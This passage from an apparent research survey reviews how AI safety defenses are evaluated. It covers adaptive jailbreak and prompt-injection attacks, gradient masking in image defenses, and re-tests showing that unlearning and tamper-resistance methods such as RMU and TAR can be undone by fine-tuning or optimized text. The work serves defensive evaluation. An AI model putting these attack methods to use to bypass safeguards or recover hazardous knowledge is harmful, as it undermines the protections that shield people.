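The collective figure pools the efforts of up to several hundred people per scenario, whereas the search ran once in each, and its results varied a good deal from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the competition shows that the search missed attacks that somebody could find, which is what matters for a defense facing many attackers, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

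The share of individual submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of how well the defenses work. With MELON, that share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini. With PromptGuard, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on another version, although a filter is very unlikely to have made the attack easier. Participants differed in skill and some submitted the same text repeatedly, so the averages depend on who took part as well as on the defense.

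### Limits of the study and later tests

Nasr and colleagues chose an automated method for each defense instead of running every method on all twelve, so a different choice might have raised some of the rates. The rates also can't be used to rank the defenses, because a jailbreak rate on HarmBench and an injection rate on AgentDojo measure success at different goals, with different models and attackers. The table's Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the filter had made impossible. The AgentDojo results come from 80 cases, and the attackers had more computing power than many real ones would.

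The choice of defenses matters more for a general conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before they read any outside text. Against these systems, planted text couldn't have changed the plan in most of the selected scenarios, so the attack would have failed. They omitted them because such systems suit only some tasks and reduce usefulness, which is a fair reason. But the twelve defenses they tested therefore exclude a class that their attacks probably couldn't have broken so easily.

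Research since then has mostly confirmed the gap for the kinds of defense in the study. The paper on reasoning-enabled task alignment retested seven of them on a small model, Qwen3-4B. It found that static attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that jailbreak filters which nearly eliminated a fixed attack let an adaptive attacker through in about one episode in three. Both papers promote rival defenses, but a separate 2025 study also supports the result. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes that study, in which Zhan and colleagues got past each of eight injection defenses more than half the time.

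The exceptions are mostly defenses that don't leave the decision to a language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model. Across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, it broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. When ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is much easier to write for a known secret than for harmful advice, so the result may not apply to attacks with other goals.

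*AutoDojo* tested DRIFT, another defense for agents, with its generated attacks. Compared with the static test, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on one model, from 3.9% to 9.0% on another and from 0.3% to 1.5% on a third. The rate more than doubled each time, but the increases of about one to five percentage points were far smaller than those for MELON.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the attacker knows a defense's policy and optimizes against it. The paper states that nobody yet knew whether defenses such as CaMeL and Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a fixed policy, would hold up under a strong attack of this kind.

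### Adaptive attacks that missed

Authors who know all this and write an attack for their own defense can still greatly overestimate how well it works. By 2020 most researchers on image defenses had accepted the need for adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of their study. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they examined below what had been claimed, while keeping to each paper's threat model. They sent their results to each paper's authors before publication. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the attacks, and the other didn't reply.

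A few of the thirteen papers had no real adaptive test. The more instructive cases are those in which the authors tried.

*The Odds are Odd* is a defense that detects altered images by adding random noise to them. Let z_i(x) be the score that the classifier gives class i for image x, let y be the class it predicts, and let δ be the noise. For each other class i, the defense calculates

E[z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)] + [z_y(x) − z_i(x)]

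where E is the average over many samples of noise, and rejects the image if the total is too high. The first term is high if noise tends to change the classifier's mind. The second is high if the classifier is very confident about the image without noise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that adding noise to an ordinary photograph reduces the predicted class's lead from 8 points to 7, a drop of 1. A standard attack pushes the classifier as far as possible toward a wrong answer, so the lead might fall from 30 to 12, a drop of 18. With an attack that makes the smallest change it can, a lead of 0.5 might become a deficit of 6, a drop of 6.5. A threshold of 3 would catch both attacks and pass the photograph.

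The authors realized that an attacker would try to withstand the noise, so they ran an attack that averaged over it. This lowered the first term, but the attack still maximized the classifier's confidence, which kept the second term high. They reported that the defense detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the classifier's scores for the altered image resemble its scores for an ordinary image of another class. The defense then detected 17% of attacks, or 10% in a more elaborate version. When they also averaged over the noise, as the defense's authors had, it detected none, and every altered image fooled the classifier.

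*Mixup Inference* tested its defense with an attack that averaged at the wrong stage. The defense blends the image with several randomly chosen ones, classifies each blend and averages the results. The paper's adaptive attack ran a standard attack several times and averaged the altered images it produced. But each run had failed, and averaging the failed images was unlikely to produce one that worked. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends at every step of a single attack, so that each step moved in a direction that worked for most of them. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 43.9%, compared with about 57% under the paper's attack. The same classifier without the defense had 42.5%, so nearly all of the apparent benefit disappeared. The paper's appendix describes an attack closer to the one Tramèr and colleagues used, but the published code ran the weaker one.

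The third case, *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, is the least blameworthy. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that its authors had done everything right and that the defense would resist their attacks. The defense gives each class a detector and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class confirms the prediction. The paper's own attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. If the classifier now labeled the image a cat, the attack might be raising the dog detector's score, which didn't affect whether the defense accepted the image. Since the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, this would use up changes needed to fool the cat detector.

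Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, pushed both the classifier and the detector toward it, and kept the best result over all the classes. This lowered the defended accuracy from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defense, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training alone, the established method that version built on. Neither final accuracy is near zero, and using twice as many steps and ten restarts lowered them by only one more point, so the defense kept some of its claimed strength.

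None of the three attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues thought the tools for a proper test already existed and the authors had misapplied them, perhaps because papers that break defenses usually describe the attack that finally worked but not how it was found. They also found signs of trouble in the published results. On a classifier with adversarial training, the adaptive attack against *Mixup Inference* had done little better than one that ignored the defense. For a defense of speech recognition, the authors' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise it could add. An attack with no such limit should always succeed eventually, because it can add enough noise to drown out the recording.

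### Whether adaptation can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from this work that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool, "no matter how sophisticated," could test defenses comprehensively. If they are right, a careful test will always depend on the skill of whoever runs it.

As evidence, they compared their handmade attacks with AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, which combines several attacks that need no adjustment by the user. Its creators had tested it on four of the same thirteen defenses. On two of those, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the handmade attack broke the defense completely. AutoAttack couldn't run on many of the other defenses, such as those that detect and reject altered images.

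But AutoAttack applies the same procedures to every defense. Researchers have since used language models to adapt attacks to each defense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the paper and code for a defense and had them write an attack. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 75% of defenses that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original, messier code. The best agent on the original code reached 21%. Even giving agents a paper describing a successful attack on the defense didn't help much. When published, these results supported Tramèr and colleagues, but the models tested are now well out of date.

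In language-model tests in late 2025, however, Nasr and colleagues used a search attack with essentially the same design against every defense in the table, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time in most combinations. When they gave it a description of MELON, it soon found a way to behave differently in the hidden run, the kind of insight Tramèr and colleagues expected only from a person. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents rewrote the attack algorithms. The resulting attacks, which use the model's weights, outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection.

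The agents in *Claudini* produced no fundamentally new kind of algorithm, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no new strategy in the results of their search. Tramèr and colleagues had likewise recombined familiar tools when they built attacks by hand. If adapting an attack mostly means choosing and adjusting known methods, a program that can try hundreds of combinations should be good at it.

In these studies, people still adapted the attacks partly by hand. Nasr and colleagues wrote a separate scoring rule for each defense they attacked with reinforcement learning, and a poor rule can misdirect the whole attack. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models unrelated to the defense, and someone had to look at the outputs to notice this.

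Automated attacks can also miss things that simpler methods find. In the human competition, for example, automated attacks reached 69%, while human attackers reached 100%. In *AutoDojo*, the generated attacks sometimes did worse than the static template against weak defenses, because the benchmark requires every new injection to differ from the ones it started with.

Authors can now run such attacks on their own finished defenses with little effort. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its automated attack against the final version of its guard for AI agents. The guard cut the attack's success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% in the category covering private data and its movement, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the category that proved hardest to protect. The attack had just three rounds of refinement, so these rates could rise with more effort, but readers still learn much more from the uneven results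 than they would have from a static score.

*RAISED* ran the published code of PISmith, the reinforcement-learning attack, against its own defense and several others. For most combinations of model and defense, the attack never succeeded, so it had no way to learn which attempts were better than others. The paper says that a failed optimization run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that its defense resists static attacks.

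## Attacks run with too little effort

An attack can fit a defense's design and still fail because the tester ran it badly. The tester may run too few steps, start from only one point, leave the settings untuned, optimize a poor objective or try each goal only once. Any of these faults lowers the measured attack success rate, so the result looks the same as one from a strong defense.

### Poorly chosen settings

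The standard step-by-step attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. After each step, it brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original. The tester chooses the number of steps, their size, the starting point and the loss.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't necessarily make up for a poorly chosen step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few steps, before reaching the best altered image it could have found. An attack of 1,000 steps may therefore be little stronger than a much shorter one. Their version starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

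The starting point matters because the attack moves toward whatever nearby change raises the loss, so it can get stuck at a low peak. Restarting from another random point may lead to a higher one.

The most common loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, small changes to the pixels barely change it, and the computer rounds the effect to zero. On one published model, a cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. An attack using a loss based on the gaps between the classifier's scores lowered it to 41.16%. The original evaluation avoided this problem, and the published figure was 43.17%, but anyone who relied on the cross-entropy attack would have published a figure almost twice as high.

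### Masked gradients

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each value the attacker can change. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value were increased. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so an attacker who tried changes at random would rarely find a harmful combination. With the gradient, the attacker can work out a useful direction for all 3,072 in one calculation.

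A defense masks its gradients when it spoils this information without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a hypothetical classifier looks at a single brightness value between 0 and 1 and answers "cat" whenever the value is below 0.54. The original image has a value of 0.50, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.10. Without a defense, the gradient shows that a higher value raises the loss, so the attack increases the value step by step until the answer changes at 0.54.

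Now suppose the defender rounds the value to the nearest tenth before classifying it. Everything between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5, so a small change to the input doesn't affect the loss. The gradient is zero, and the attack ends where it began, at 0.50. The attacker can still choose 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and fools the classifier. Rounding moved the weakness only from 0.54 to about 0.55, but the measured attack success rate dropped from 100% to zero. An author who looks only at that rate can't tell this defense from one with no adversarial examples within the limit.

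Seven of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied had disabled the standard attacks this way. All nine came from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and their authors claimed they could withstand attackers with full access. Within each paper's threat model, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven, leaving accuracy between 0% and 9%. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and their claimed accuracy held up.

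One of the six, thermometer encoding, works much like the rounding example. It converts each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones, a step that has no useful gradient. The original paper reported 80% accuracy under attack when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they checked the classifier's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone.

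Randomness can mask a gradient too. Another of the defenses resized each image at random and added a random border, so a gradient calculated for one size and border didn't work for the next. Its authors attacked it with a small, fixed set of these patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the whole range of patterns, which reduced accuracy to zero.

### More than fifty models under the same attacks

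Croce and Hein wanted a test that didn't depend on the skill of whoever ran it. Their AutoAttack combines two versions of their improved PGD, one for each loss, with two older attacks. One older attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The other makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

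They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of 49 models without random components, all but one had lower accuracy under attack than the papers had reported. The gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than thirty for eight. Accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomized defenses, by more than ten points in seven of them.

In the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The paper's own test had used 200 steps with 180 restarts, far more than AutoAttack does.

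Most of the other drops were under five points, so the typical paper overstated its accuracy slightly and a minority overstated it badly. The large errors also distorted the ranking of methods. One model had a reported accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.04% for standard adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 26.93% and 44.04%.

AutoAttack used about as much computing power as the original evaluations did on average, so a shortage of it can't explain most of the gap. Better step sizes, better losses and a wider variety of attacks are more likely explanations. The random search cut one defense's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 20.44%, while none of the attacks that used gradients got it below 32%, a pattern that masked gradients would produce. Some authors didn't reply to Croce and Hein or couldn't supply a model, so the sample may leave out some of the weaker work.

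### Where image defenses stand now

Those figures describe image classifiers in 2020, and testing has improved since. AutoAttack is now a widely accepted test, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 98 models in the leaderboard's most crowded category, where the attacker may change each color value in a small photograph by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Their average accuracy under attack was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, compared with 59.53% for the best in the equivalent part of Croce and Hein's test. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but attacks can still make it misclassify about one in five of those.

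Even so, AutoAttack can make a defense it isn't suited to look much stronger than it is. Some recent defenses pair each class with a dummy class and count "dummy cat" as "cat". When AutoAttack pushes a picture of a cat away from "cat", the picture lands in "dummy cat", so the defense still gives the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pushed the image away from both classes at once, which reduced the accuracy of a leading defense of this kind from 58.61% to 29.52%.

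Masked gradients haven't disappeared either. A 2024 defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines a classifier's readings of an image at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking. Using adaptive methods that were already standard, they cut the defense's accuracy from 62% to 11% on one widely used image dataset and from 48% to 14% on another.

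### One attempt per goal

A tester can also weaken an attack by trying it only once on each goal. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the attack has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a tester who tries each of 100 goals once has a 37% chance of seeing no successes and reporting an attack success rate of 0%. An attacker who tried each goal 100 times would achieve about 63 of them.

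This calculation assumes that all the goals are equally hard. An average of 1% could also mean that the attack always works on one goal in a hundred and never on the others, in which case repetition adds nothing. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of repetition, because they can't calculate it from a single-attempt average. The effect also depends on the system. Resending a prompt is useless if the model always gives the same reply, but repeating a training run against a model's weights can give a different result with each random seed.

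### Circuit Breakers tested again

The Circuit Breakers defense shows how several of these faults can combine in a test of a language model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the defense, which trains a model to divert internal activity leading toward a harmful answer before it writes that answer.

The defense's original evaluation included an embedding attack. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and this attack changes those numbers directly. It requires access to the model's weights, but it can make tiny changes, as an attack on an image can, and create inputs that no typed text would produce. The evaluation used it to stand in for a worst-case attacker. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on one of the two models tested and 15.7% on the other.

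Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, kept this attack but used a different optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into steps) and a different starting point. This raised the success rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. When they also generated several responses for each goal instead of one, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on both models.

The original authors had thus chosen a suitable, even demanding, attack but run it with settings that hid most of its strength. Some of the last increase could come from scoring errors adding up over repeated attempts, but that build-up doesn't affect the first increase, which was about 42 points on each model.

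A person using a chatbot through a website can't run an embedding attack, so the 100% result is weak evidence about typed jailbreaks, but other tests did find weaknesses to those. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an independent check from 2024, reports that every attack in the original evaluation tried to make the model produce a chosen sequence of words, and that the defended model was moderately vulnerable to attacks using a different sequence. Nasr and colleagues later succeeded every time with attacks written as text. In an online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one participant still thought the defense generalized better than most.

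Attackers who choose their words this way usually try to get the model to begin its reply agreeably, hoping it will go on to give the harmful answer. But a model may begin agreeably and then refuse, or give a harmful answer that starts some other way. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes work by Geisler and colleagues that replaced this objective with one based on the range of answers the model might give. The attack's success rate against a defended model rose from 2% to 50%.

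A defense can also look strong because the attack used to test it had a poor objective. JBShield flags a prompt only if the model's internal activity shows signs of both a harmful subject and a jailbreak. The original JBShield paper tested an attack that weakened the first sign and strengthened the second, and reported a 0% success rate on one model. But an attacker only needs to keep one sign low, and has no reason to strengthen the other. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tried three objectives in turn, using the failures of each to design the next. The final attack suppressed both the sign of a harmful subject and the model's tendency to refuse, and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. The simpler versions hadn't reliably beaten the defense, so a team that stopped there would have greatly overrated it.

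### Why authors stop early

Some defenses require heavy computation to attack properly. Diffusion-based purification cleans an image by adding noise and then removing it over many steps, each of which requires a pass through a neural network. To calculate the exact gradient, an attacker has to work backward through every pass, which takes a lot of memory. Some researchers instead approximated the gradient or left the cleaning stage out of the calculation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that two of these defenses, DiffPure and GDMP, did worse than originally claimed when attacked using exact gradients averaged over the randomness. The attack in *AMRM-Pure* (2026) takes 200 steps and averages 20 random runs at each step, for a total of 4,000 gradients per image.

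Authors can also overestimate how much computation an attack needs. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the random resizing defense, said that an attack over more random patterns would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran essentially that attack. "PixelDefend" ruled out a direct attack partly because of the computation involved, but Athalye and colleagues carried one out by approximating the difficult part of the gradient.

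Deadlines probably contribute too, because a team two weeks from submission has little time to rebuild an attack that seems adequate. None of these re-tests measured how much deadlines matter.

Authors also have little reason to keep testing after a weak attack on their defense fails, because that is the result they hoped for, even if a mistake in the code caused it. Sabre, an image defense presented at a leading security conference in 2024, had supposedly cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. Its authors even reported higher accuracy under attack than without one, which should have made them suspect the attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced the results to a bug, and changing one line of code raised the success rate to 100%. Sabre's authors then revised the defense three times, and each revision contained another bug that invalidated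 the results.

Critics make such mistakes too. Some members of the Zhang et al. team accidentally allowed changes ten times larger than the defense's stated limit in their first report on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The figures above come from the corrected version.

### When a small budget is fair

Testing with a small attack budget is reasonable when real attackers would face the same limit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how many requests each user sends and suspend accounts that keep asking for harmful help. An attacker who plants instructions in an email may get only a few chances before the recipient notices. In these cases the threat model can state a limit, and the test should allow attacks up to that limit.

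A test's limit on attacker effort has to cover preparation as well as attempts on the live system. An attacker might spend weeks developing a prompt on a similar model that anyone can download, then send it to the real target once. Several people can also divide the attempts among many accounts. A limit of ten requests per user therefore doesn't justify a test in which the attacker makes only ten attempts in total.

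Attackers who have the model's weights can run an attack on their own computers for as long as they can pay for it. Nobody can enforce a limit on their attempts, and the developer sees none of the failures. The original embedding attack on Circuit Breakers assumed such an attacker, so there was no reason under that threat model to stop after one response per goal.

An author can still claim that a defense makes attacks take more computation. Derya and Sunar do this for their own replacement for JBShield. Their best attack against it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That multiple means little without the starting amount, because needing thirteen hours on a rented processor would deter far fewer people than needing thirteen months. The 7% is also their own reported result, and another team may find an attack that takes less computation.

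## Unlearning and tamper-resistance claims tested again

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, filters and account limits no longer apply, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests, but a few steps of fine-tuning (further training, usually on a small set of examples) can remove this protection.

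Unlearning and tamper-resistance are meant to provide stronger protection. Under the strictest definition of unlearning, the finished model should be indistinguishable from one never trained on the unwanted data, so an attacker would have nothing to recover. Tamper-resistance should at least make removing a protection much more work for an attacker.

These promises have to hold against a wide range of attacks. Someone with the weights can choose the training examples, the optimizer, and the size and number of training steps. They can train all the weights or only a small set of added ones, delete some weights, or alter the model's internal activity while it runs. The developer has to settle on one defense before release, and an attacker can then study it, try many attacks, and keep only the one that worked best.

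### Removing knowledge and hiding it

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, rather than testing hazardous knowledge directly. The theory is that a model without this expert knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge.

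Each question has four options, so picking at random scores about 25%. If a model can reliably answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy will average k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, a model that scores 64.4% can reliably answer about 53% of the questions, and one that scores 29.9% can reliably answer about 7%.

A score near 25% shows only that the model didn't reliably pick the right letters under the conditions of the test. The knowledge may be gone, but the model may instead produce noise whenever the subject comes up, or be unable to give a letter even though it could explain the answer in a sentence. Unlearning may also have made the model worse at everything.

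One way to test whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only hid it is to fine-tune the model on text that doesn't contain that knowledge. If the model then gives the right answers again, the knowledge was probably never removed. Two 2024 studies ran this test, and both found that the right answers returned.

### Ten unrelated examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined RMU, which they considered the most powerful method then available for unlearning hazardous knowledge. RMU, which appeared in the same paper as WMDP, trains a model so that hazardous text makes its internal activity noisy and it writes gibberish when the subject comes up. The model handles other text much as before.

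They tested the public RMU version of the model Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions. They trained one with NPO, a general unlearning method, and the other with DPO, a common form of safety training, to refuse questions on the same subjects. In every test, they counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so that a refusal couldn't hide knowledge left in the model.

The table gives the percentage of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions that each version answered correctly. The original Zephyr scored 64.4%.

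| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimized text placed before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Editing the model's internal activity | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The last row is the strongest evidence that RMU hides knowledge. The unrelated examples came from the retain set, which is text the model is supposed to keep understanding, such as general biology, and by definition excludes the hazardous material. Fine-tuning on ten of these examples raised RMU's accuracy by 31.7 points, or about 400 more correct answers. Ten passages could hardly have taught the model 400 expert facts, even if some of them were about biology. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered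 completely.

The first attack in the table is a stronger version of one that RMU's developers had already tried. They reported that GCG, a standard method of searching for text that will make a model comply, didn't work. Łucki and colleagues point out that RMU's noise interferes with the search, so GCG can fail on a model that still has the knowledge. This is the same problem as masked gradients in image classifiers. Łucki and colleagues instead searched for text that would keep the model from recognizing the subject. They optimized the text on only six questions, but it raised RMU's accuracy on the whole set from 29.9% to 53.9%.

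An attacker may gain less than these scores suggest. Some of the optimized texts got the model to hold a normal conversation about the questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that recovered the most correct answer letters didn't always stop the model from producing gibberish.

Most of these attacks also go beyond what RMU's developers claimed to resist. The developers assumed an attacker who could only send inputs and see outputs, and they themselves reported that fine-tuning on the hazardous data brought the knowledge back. Fine-tuning, deleting weights and editing internal activity all require access to the weights, so the success of these attacks isn't evidence of overstatement as this report defines it. It does show that "unlearning" was the wrong word for what RMU does. The optimized text is closer to what the developers claimed to resist, because they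 had tested that type of attack. Finding the text requires the weights, but anyone can paste it in once it's found.

NPO held up better than RMU against every attack in the table, which may mean that it removes some of the knowledge. It also did more damage to the model's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The NPO version scored 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

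### RepNoise and TAR

Two other defenses were meant to resist attackers who have the model's weights. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. Its developers reported that after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful questions and answers, the model still refused over 90% of the harmful questions in their test.

TAR, introduced by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates attacks during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much the attack achieved. It then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. The first version of the paper described tests against 28 adversaries and resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. On the biology questions, accuracy after an attack averaged 31.3% for TAR, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended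 model.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their study comes unusually close to measuring overstatement directly. They attacked the models the original teams had released, mostly used attacks those teams claimed their defenses could withstand, and asked the teams to confirm that they had reproduced the methods correctly. They then changed small parts of the evaluation.

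They began by shuffling the training examples. RepNoise's published code presented the examples in the same order every time, so the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, left everything else alone and ran the attack five times. The published result fell within the range of the five runs. But at two of the three learning rates in the original paper's main results, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. (The learning rate controls the size of each training step.)

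The results for TAR were similar. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on a model that was supposed to have lost its knowledge of biological weapons. The original paper had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, and the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score. Each run took 1,000 steps, so even if all five count toward the attacker's budget, the total is 5,000, the top of the range that Tamirisa and colleagues had given as a reasonable limit.

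Qi and colleagues also replaced the original teams' fine-tuning programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attack on RepNoise then succeeded consistently, making the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR generally became steadier and more successful. The programs differed in several small ways, including which parts of the text counted toward the loss, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

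The next change was to the attack's settings. Training runs often start with a warm-up, during which the step size grows from very small to its full value. One of TAR's original attacks, which used a warm-up of 30 steps and then a constant step size, sometimes failed. It succeeded reliably with a warm-up of 100 steps and a step size that gradually declined afterward.

This seems to be because TAR makes the start of fine-tuning unstable. In the original attacks, the gradients in the first few steps were very large, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model the attacker was trying to restore. A longer warm-up keeps those early steps small. Tamirisa and colleagues had run into a similar problem while developing TAR, when an earlier training objective produced a model that disrupted the attacker's first few steps but had little effect on later ones.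 They switched to an objective that blocked the simulated attacks throughout, but the released model's defense still depended partly on disrupting the start of fine-tuning.

The last change was to the test format, with no attack on the weights. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters. TAR's first public model scored about 25% this way. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format, let it answer in its own words, and had GPT-4o or a person identify the option it chose. It then scored above 45%.

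TAR's developers independently found a cause. The data meant to preserve harmless knowledge had included a lot of biology, so they removed the biology and released a second model. That model's score didn't rise in the chat format, but it often produced nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. The original paper had reported an average loss of 10.6 points in general knowledge, but no damage this severe.

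"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" claimed that TAR resists fine-tuning in general and restricts the knowledge itself. The first claim covers shuffling, the new program and the longer warm-up, which are all ordinary choices in fine-tuning. The second covers the chat format, which is how people normally use the model.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored most of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The original claim was about fine-tuning on harmful data, so this test goes slightly beyond it, but the result also casts doubt on the developers' explanation that RepNoise works by removing harmful information. TAR failed the same kind of test when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the data it was supposed to retain.

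### An average over 28 attacks

The TAR paper overstated the defense's strength partly because its main table averaged the results over all the attacks. For biology, 20 of the 28 attacks were versions of the same fine-tuning attack on the same data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights, and LoRA largely broke the defense.

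Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 27% and two raise it to 65%. The average is just under 30%, which makes the defense look as if it nearly always holds. An attacker who reads the full results will use one of the two attacks that work and get 65%.

Tamirisa and colleagues had already published the LoRA results, so a careful reader could have found the failure without a new experiment. In a revised version of the paper, they repeat each attack with several seeds and report that TAR's robustness varies against LoRA fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates. In that version, TAR's average for biology after 26 attacks is 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU.

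### Training for longer

RepNoise and TAR are only two defenses, both from 2024. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen and found that each was designed around a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. They predicted that continued training would change the model more than the defense was designed to handle.

To test this, they applied six defenses to each of four models and fine-tuned every combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. RepNoise, TAR and RMU weren't among the six. The attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers, over 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness at 21 points during each run with an automated judge that scores each response from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request.

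All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. That alone is limited evidence, since the smallest increase was only 0.022 and each run used a single seed. The average increase of 0.372 is stronger evidence, as is the comparison with undefended models under the same attack. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. Most defended models also became harmful at about the same stage of training as undefended ones, so the defenses often did little to slow the attack.

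The only defense that held was VAA, which trains a model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, and it held on only one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended Zephyr was less capable to begin with, averaging 42.5% on four general tests against 66.4% for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues don't claim that VAA would survive an even longer attack.

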